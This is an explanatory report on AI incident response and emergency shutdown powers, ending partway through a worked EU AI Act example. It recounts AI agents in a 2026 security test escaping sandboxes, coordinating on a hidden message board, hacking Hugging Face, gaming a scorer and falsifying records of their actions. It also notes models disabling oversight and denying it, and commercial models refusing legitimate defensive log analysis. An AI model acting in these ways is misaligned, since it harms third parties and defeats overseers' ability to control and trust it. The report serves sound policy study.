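# Incident response and emergency powers in AI governance frameworks

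## What incident response and emergency powers are

Incident response is the work of noticing a failure, limiting the damage, restoring service and finding out what went wrong. An emergency power is legal authority to order urgent measures, such as suspending a product, before ordinary procedures are complete. Outside AI, computer security teams have run incident response for decades, and governments hold emergency powers over aircraft, chemical plants and railways. AI laws have mostly dealt with what a developer must do before release, such as assessing risks, running tests and publishing a safety framework. They usually devote less space to what follows a failure. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and finds that only seven contain a binding requirement on halting a system or service.

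Two events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in AI law. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from using two of its newest models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Perez points out that neither the withdrawal nor the end of the intrusion resulted from a law written for AI. The government used export controls, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences.

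### The stages of a response

The stages of incident response are usually drawn from computer security. Until 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that cycle because incidents had become frequent and recovery, which once took a day or two, now often took weeks or months. The new version counts only detection, response and recovery as incident response. Preparation supports them but belongs to general risk management. Public regulation adds duties to outsiders, above all reporting to an authority, so the full sequence for AI is preparation, detection, classification, reporting, containment, coordination,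 investigation and resumption.

An invented case shows how these fit together. A group of hospitals uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software vendor that sells the system built it on a general-purpose model, one trained for many tasks, which another company runs on its own servers. When that company updates the model, the system begins to rank elderly patients with serious infections too low.

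The hospitals' response depends on whether they prepared months earlier by keeping a paper triage protocol, training nurses to use it, and authorizing somebody on the night shift to switch the ranking off without waiting for a manager. Nelson and colleagues recommend a written policy on which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, says every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and somebody has to decide what happens to the system in the meantime.

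Detection is slow here because nothing crashes and the rankings look plausible. The first sign of trouble is when a nurse notices that a patient in septic shock has waited two hours. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the abstracts for a May 2026 workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services lists "silent drift" in a model's behaviour among the failures that may not set off conventional alarms.

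The hospitals must then classify what they have found. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two categories for US guidance: attacks on an AI system, and harm that arises from its misuse or malfunction. The triage failure is a malfunction, as most AI failures appear to be. In Brennen's analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95 per cent involved no attacker. Classification also determines which legal duties apply. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers only events that have led to one of a list of serious harms, whereas US federal guidance also has terms for a near miss and for a "control incident", in which an agent's uninstructed actions compromise human oversight. If the patient recovers, a duty may exist under one definition but not another.

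Reporting means informing the state and others in the supply chain about an incident. The hospitals tell the vendor, the vendor tells the model's developer, and at least one of them tells an authority. Reporting an incident does not by itself stop it. At the NIST workshop, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned against treating incident reporting, information-sharing and incident response as the same thing, since a mechanism built for one may work poorly for the others.

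Containment often has to begin before the report is finished. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) divides the work by position in the supply chain, with organisations that operate a system disabling the affected application and providers returning to a known-safe version of the model, restricting what an agent can do or revoking access. If the hospitals switch a system off, they have to go back to paper, which is safe only if their paper procedures still work. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, therefore includes manual fallback and continuity of service alongside quarantine and preserving evidence.

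Other hospitals have bought the same product, and another vendor may have put the same model into ambulance dispatch. Coordination means finding these organisations and agreeing who does what, but no hospital has a list of them. Investigators then have to establish which version of the model processed which patient data and why the rankings changed. The last step is resumption, when someone must judge whether the repair works before letting the system run again. Perez found no AI instrument with a rule on who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need.

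### Rules that apply before harm and after it

Prevention provisions, such as a duty to test the triage system on elderly patients before selling it, apply before harm occurs. Response provisions, such as a deadline for reporting the misranking, apply once something has gone wrong. They are needed because preventive measures do not always work. *AIR* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, treats this as the premise of the whole field.

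Many rules belong to both kinds. A developer must build logging into a system before release, yet investigators need the logs only after a failure. The EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems, those used in listed sensitive areas or regulated products, to include a stop button or something similar so that a human overseer can interrupt the system. This duty applies at the design stage but is useful only in an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) extends the idea to testing: a developer that announces in advance which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and what it will do if a model passes a threshold, has already written the first part of an emergency plan.

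A rule on incident response needs to provide both the tools for responding and the authority to use them. Logs are of little use to an investigator who has no right to see them, and a stop button doesn't help if everyone near it doubts they are allowed to press it.

### The elements of an emergency power

Regulators ordinarily investigate and hear from the company before they decide. An emergency power lets an authority act first and hear objections afterwards, so its limits need to be clear in advance. Eight elements define such a power, and each can be specified for the US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, which Perez treats as a pure case of an emergency halt.

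| Element | The 737 MAX grounding |
|---|---|
| Trigger: what kind of event opens the power | Two fatal crashes |
| Standard of evidence | Preliminary evidence, within days of the second crash and before any finding of cause |
| Who decides | The Federal Aviation Administration, by its own order |
| Who must obey | US operators, and anyone flying the aircraft in US airspace |
| What the authority may order | An immediate end to flights, except that aircraft in the air could complete their soonest planned landing |
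| Duration | No fixed end date |
| Review | Courts, but only after the order has taken effect |
| What ends the order | A directive of November 2020 listing the corrective work each aircraft needed before it flew again |

Other statutes limit emergency powers differently. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order where a lawsuit is impracticable, but the order lasts sixty days at most. Perez recommends something similar for AI: an order that names the activity to stop, gives reasons, sets the conditions for resuming it, and expires after a short period unless the authority shows that the order is still necessary. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) adds that governments should define the triggers for crisis decisions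 beforehand and keep those decisions under democratic control.

The harder dispute is how much process should come before the order. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, objects that in June the government presented its evidence to Anthropic verbally and published no standard for what had triggered the action or what would satisfy it. Maldonado proposes written notice, a chance to respond and repair, fixed timelines and an appeal, with narrower measures before a general shutdown. An emergency may not allow time for all of this, and Maldonado would waive the preference for narrower measures where there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The dispute then becomes what counts as a credible risk and who decides.

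### Acting too late and acting on a false alarm

People can fail to use even the simplest emergency stop. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station, his clothing caught in the steps, and he died ten days later. Perez recounts that riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them.

AI systems are seldom stopped in time either, judging by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents that Perez analysed, nothing stopped the system. A stop was feasible in 632 of those, but the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) to carry it out did not exist. In incidents involving physical harm or agents, technology was usually what was missing. However, because the database collects reported harms, it will contain few cases in which a system was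 stopped before it did any harm. Two language models did the first coding and agreed on whether a stop was feasible only about 60 per cent of the time. The study also counted harms such as deepfakes as legal gaps by convention, which raises the legal share.

The opposite error is to stop something that was safe, or to stop far more than the danger justifies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the department issued a second order that did the same thing. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Sudden AI shutdowns also cause this kind of harm. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers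 were using one of Anthropic's models when it became unavailable in June.

To weigh the two errors, let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *L* the harm that a stop would then avert, and *C* the harm done by stopping a sound system. Stopping is the better choice when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a needless stop does a tenth of the harm it might avert, an authority should act at a probability of about 9 per cent, long before the fault is proven. Anything that makes *C* smaller, such as a paper protocol that nurses still practise, justifies acting earlier. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly concludes that in far larger emergencies, officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they should if they know it will do only manageable damage.

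A justified shutdown can still cause harm if it is carried out badly. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left its locomotive shut down. No locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

### Why AI makes response harder

Withdrawing an AI model is harder to track than grounding aircraft, because a single model may be built into thousands of products whose makers have never dealt with one another. An agent built on the model also has no single off switch. Perez distinguishes six places where an agent can be interrupted: the model, the connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies typically control them. Instructions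 already issued will still be carried out after the model is stopped, and interrupting the agent at any of the six places does not recall a payment or message it has already sent.

Released weights are the strongest limit on any shutdown power. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can repair the model, restrict it or cut users off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) judges shutdown relatively straightforward as long as systems stay in data centres. Once a developer publishes the weights, an order to that developer cannot disable the copies other people hold. A government could still tell the websites that distribute models to take one down, which would slow its spread, though Perez found no AI instrument addressed to those sites.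 Even an order to delete a model from known computers depends largely on the owner's word, because outsiders cannot readily confirm that no copy survives.

Maldonado concludes that open-weight models should be evaluated before publication, and that a government should not restrict a hosted model without first showing that open or foreign models lack the same capability. The first conclusion follows directly from the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. The second makes sense for dangerous knowledge but not for malfunctions, since a triage system that misranks patients needs to be stopped regardless of what its competitors can do.

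The causes of an incident are also hard to reconstruct. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike told the NIST workshop that AI infrastructure is short-lived and often unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, said there that an investigation fails unless someone had already recorded the conditions needed to reproduce the event. The AI system itself may make the record unreliable. In experiments that Perez reviews, models disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. The scenarios were artificial, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

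Finally, AI may cause harm before any product is on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret the EU's reporting duty in light of its purpose.

### Legal status and the questions for comparison

How useful any of these provisions is in a crisis depends on its legal status. A law binds once it takes effect, which may be well after it passes. New York's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it is still a bill and binds nobody until it becomes law. An outline is at an even earlier stage, describing rules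 that nobody has enacted and that often haven't been drafted as legal text.

Companies choose whether to sign a code of practice, but signing can have legal effects because signatories to the EU's code for general-purpose AI models can use it to demonstrate compliance with binding duties. Guidance only makes recommendations. Organisations outside the US government, for instance, can choose whether to follow NIST's incident response publication.

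With that status in view, six questions make very different regimes comparable:

- What event counts, and does the definition include near misses, testing and internal use?
- Who must report it, to whom and by when?
- Who can suspend a system, and on what ground?
- Who coordinates the companies and authorities involved?
- Who investigates, and with what right to see the records?
- What must happen before the system runs again?

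## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and those that followed

The attack on Hugging Face began during a safety test. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well it can find and exploit software flaws. In July 2026 it was running one such test, ExploitGym, on several models. Two of them took part in the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do.

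Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But all the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave one another messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get onto the internet. There they found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between July 11 and July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

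### Timeline of the response

The dates below come mainly from the two companies' own accounts.

| Date (2026) | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Early warning | Agents in training reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access and an agent using a message board. |
| June 27 | Early warning | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
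| July 5 | Partial containment | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package service and takes it offline. |
| July 7 | Resumption | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Escape | Agents regain internet access and rebuild their message board. |
| July 11–13 | Intrusion | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's infrastructure until the company cuts them off. |
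| By July 16 | Notice to authorities | Hugging Face reports the attack to law enforcement and discloses it publicly, without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 | Detection by OpenAI | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs. |
| July 20 | Notice to the victim | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely. |
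| July 21 | Public disclosure | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| July 25 | Further containment | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype. |

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert eight days after the compromise began, in response to a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. On July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, so the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

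Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack. In its disclosure, published on a Thursday, the company said it detected the attack "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

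Safety filters also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It now advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident.

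It is less clear which authorities OpenAI notified. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its agent was involved. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had replied by July 23. OpenAI did report the attack to the European Commission's AI Office, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), but it is unclear whether EU law required this.

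### The missed warnings

OpenAI had three chances to act before July 8. The team that noticed the message board in late May did not make its significance clear to the people who handled the outage in July. The June 27 responders understood that agents were using the package service to communicate and move through the network, but the run continued for another week. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, and the clean-up happened to erase their messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents had found another way out.

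OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such cases. Restarting the tests was the clearest failure, because the company had repaired one flaw without establishing why its agents were looking for flaws, and nobody outside the company had to agree that testing could safely continue.

Containment was slow even inside one company. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family, but on July 29 they found another version still running and shut that down too.

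### METR's investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to see more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

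About 1,200 agents had used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Recruiters pressed agents with little time left into running experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it.

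The investigation also corrected OpenAI's July 21 statement that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the answer to any exercise within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a check on whether they had reached the answer by the intended method. They expected the scorer to run this check because they had read the published description of ExploitGym. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

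The most awkward finding for future investigators is that the evidence itself may be unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had successfully falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases found were small, obvious trials meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not exclude subtler ones. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the material. They caught it making errors and describing events too charitably, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.

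OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the company's own inquiry or its planned repairs. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the prototype. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies almost entirely on what OpenAI said.

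The terms also limited the investigators' independence. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. They state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. They also admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced their editing. The report still reveals far more than outsiders usually get to see, and the correction about motive is a reason to take the findings seriously.

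### Disclosures by other developers and testers

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour reckless because the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more.

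Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing, as CNN reported that month. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google did not tell the public until nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that during one of its own tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

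OpenAI also discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The company waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. In July, by contrast, it had told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection. Fischer and Presta find that companies still largely decide for themselves when and what to report.

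### The dispute over causes

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that these incidents happened because the test environments failed, not because the models outsmarted the people overseeing them. Thallam contends that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them.

OpenAI's own report contains much evidence for this explanation. Many research workloads shared a single credential. The service meant to keep agents off the internet was itself connected to it, and on July 19 agents took over a machine through a publicly known flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise stresses the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Many of the company's repairs were also conventional, such as blocking outbound traffic, removing the package service and isolating each workload more strictly. Anthropic's configuration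 error fits the same explanation.

Others emphasize the role of the models more. Researchers said in Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a cyber operation carried out by a language model.

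Training may have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to cheat by probing the test system became more common during a training run for the prototype, and that training then reinforced them. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

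The British case is the most direct test of the two views. If a model attacks only because it thinks it is in a simulation, telling it the truth should stop it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

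Thallam is probably right that a better-built sandbox would have stopped the July attack. But agents escaped again about a day after OpenAI's repairs, through a previously unknown flaw, which makes it hard to accept the claim that they did not outsmart anyone. Once customers give agents internet access for ordinary work, a sandbox cannot protect people, so protection has to come from the model's training and from monitoring. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. The two sides are closer on policy than on causes, since Thallam also suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents.

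### Questions for regulators

It is unclear whether developers should have to report incidents that occur during testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, cites the attack as an example of AI evading human control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and ExploitGym was a structured test. The intrusion would have affected Hugging Face in the same way if OpenAI had been selling the model rather than testing it.

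Regulators must also decide whether developers have to report near misses. On June 27 and July 5, OpenAI had evidence that its agents were breaking through internal controls, but the agents had not yet compromised Hugging Face. If the duty to report depended on serious harm, it would have begun only on July 11, too late for an authority to question the restart. Requiring developers to report every security alert would bury the important ones, so the rule needs a threshold that a developer can apply within hours. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met even the definition in California's law.

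According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving and wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those experts would be able to run the models and analyse their training data. In July, METR could do neither and saw only what OpenAI agreed to share. A public investigator with a legal right to the records would still need enough staff and computing power to read them.

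## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

On paper, the EU AI Act lets national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, demand the documentation and training data of a high-risk AI system, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. The approach comes from European product-safety law, which requires a company that makes lifts or toys to show before sale that they meet the rules and to take them back if they turn out to be dangerous. The Act places similar duties on makers of high-risk AI.

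High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives examples including exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety part of a product covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, as in robot-assisted surgery. The "provider" is the company that supplies a system under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. In the triage case, the software vendor is the provider and the hospitals are deployers.

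The Act is binding law, but many of its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The Digital Omnibus did not change this definition, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

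The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until November 7, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is therefore the best available indication of how officials read the definition, but it is not binding and still has blanks where examples should go.

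| Harm in Article 3(49) | The draft guidance's interpretation |
|---|---|
| (a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes hospital admission, lasting impairment, and psychological illness that prevents normal daily life |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, somebody must rebuild physical infrastructure or essential records are lost for good |
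| (c) Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that can no longer serve its purpose, with damage above 5 per cent of its purchase price; for the environment, factors include how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible |

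Disruption under (b) must be both serious and irreversible. If a faulty grid controller blacks out a city for a day and power returns with nothing destroyed, the blackout does not qualify under (b), although a death during it would fall under (a).

The fundamental rights category is harder to apply. The Act does not say that the infringement must be serious, but the Commission's draft guidance interprets it that way so that authorities don't receive too many reports about minor breaches. Yet the draft also gives a single wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm, so a bank's software supplier could not tell whether it must report one such refusal.

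The word "indirectly" matters because many high-risk systems only advise a person, who then makes the decision. Without it, a provider could argue that a doctor, rather than the software, caused an injury. The European Commission's draft would treat a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading, the resulting injury counts as indirectly caused by the system. The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors, which will lead to disputes over whether a tired clinician's trust in a bad ranking was such an error or was foreseeable.

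Near misses fall outside the definition, but they can still trigger other duties.

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use. Much of that data has to come from deployers. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for providers' monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027.

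The next duties apply when a system presents a "risk", which EU product law defines as a potential to harm health, safety or other protected interests beyond what is acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. Article 26 requires a deployer that has reason to think ordinary use of the system may create such a risk to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, and the authority, without undue delay. Article 20 requires a provider that learns of the risk to immediately investigate the causes and inform the authority. For example, if triage software ranks a septic patient too low but a nurse notices and treats the patient in time, there is no serious incident, but the hospital may still have to stop using the software and report the risk.

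This stopping rule is stronger than it may look, because it requires neither an injury nor an official's order. But it does not require the deployer to have a backup procedure, so a hospital with no paper protocol has an obvious reason to decide that the risk is still unproven.

If a provider has reason to believe its system breaches the Act, Article 20 also requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to tell distributors and deployers. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching new customers. Recall, as the Act defines it, includes disabling a system that deployers already have, so a provider that hosts its own software can recall it by switching it off. If customers run their own copies, the provider needs their cooperation to carry out a recall.

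Once harm has occurred, the provider must report it to the authority of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current official text, sets these maximum reporting times, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
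| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement: broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries | 2 days |

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, without waiting for the deadline. After a death, suspicion is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report first. This matters most for infrastructure, because two days is seldom long enough to find out whether damage is irreversible, and the European Commission asks for an initial report when it isn't. The Commission also interprets a deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

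The AI Act exempts many incidents from its reporting rules when other laws already cover them. For medical devices, only rights infringements must be reported under the Act, and medical-device law covers other incidents. If the triage software is legally a medical device, the vendor would report a patient's death under that law. Article 73 makes a similar exception for providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties. The Commission's draft extends this exception to AI in electricity, water, gas, road traffic and digital infrastructure, because cybersecurity and resilience laws already require operators in those sectors to report incidents.

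Under that reading, the two-day infrastructure deadline would cover few incidents. The reading also goes further than the Act's text, which exempts a provider only if the provider itself has equivalent duties. Often the company with those duties is the utility that bought the software. Elsewhere, the draft says that a severe disruption reported under cybersecurity law is also a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. The final guidance will have to resolve this inconsistency.

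The Omnibus also did not create a single reporting point. A cyberattack that corrupts an AI system and exposes personal data may require separate reports under AI, cybersecurity and data-protection law. Cybersecurity law alone requires a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after the notification. The Commission has promised to explain the overlaps.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could distort later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs as examples of such changes. The provider does not need permission, so it can still meet its duty to correct a fault immediately by informing the authority and then installing the repair.

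### What an authority can order

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. If a product presents a serious risk, meaning one likely and severe enough to require rapid intervention, the authority must ban its supply, or have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will remove the risk. It then alerts the Commission and other countries through a rapid information system.

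Companies normally get at least ten working days to comment before such an order. An authority that orders a recall within the seven-day deadline will therefore usually have to rely on an exception for urgent threats to health, safety or other public interests. The exception lets it act first, provided it hears the company as soon as possible and promptly reviews the order. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to a true emergency power, though it has no expiry date.

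Article 79 sets out a slower procedure for any AI system that presents a risk, whether or not it is high-risk. If the authority evaluates the system and finds that it does not comply with the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority may provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled there.

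Article 82 lets an authority require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still threatens health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. Without this power, an authority would have to find a legal breach before it could deal with a hazard that nobody foresaw when drafting the rules. However, Article 82 does not mention withdrawal or recall, and it sets no deadline for the Commission to review the authority's measures.

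A provisional measure under Article 79 can lead to restrictions across the Union. The national authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified and every member state must impose suitable restrictions. If one objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company and to decide within six months of the notification whether the measure is justified. Every member state must act if the Commission finds that it is; otherwise the first country must withdraw it. The deadlines fall to 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision when the measure concerns a practice the Act prohibits outright. Since December 2, 2026, these practices have included apps that "undress" people in photographs.

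The Omnibus also moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models under a separate regime. The Office now supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and regulated products. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either category report serious incidents to the Office. The Office can order the same measures as a national authority, but it must first notify the authority of any country whose market the order affects.

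Two details of this arrangement could cause trouble. First, the Office must forward each report to the authority in the provider's home country, but it has no such duty to the country where the harm occurred, which may have to rely on the deployer to inform it. Second, when a national authority asks the Office to act against a provider, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

The penalty for failing to report to a national authority depends on that country's law, because the Act's list of fines, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, omits the reporting duty in Article 73. The European Union closed this gap only for companies under the AI Office, which can fine them for breaching any applicable provision.

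### An example, day by day

Suppose a fire service in Austria uses AI to rank emergency calls, a use listed in Annex III. The vendor launched the system in 2028, after the postponed rules took effect. National authorities supervise it because the vendor built it on another company's model. Fire services in Poland and Spain use it too.

| Day | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A dispatcher notices that calls about headaches and dizziness, typical of carbon monoxide poisoning, rank near the bottom. The fire service stops using the system and informs the vendor and the authority. | Article 26 |
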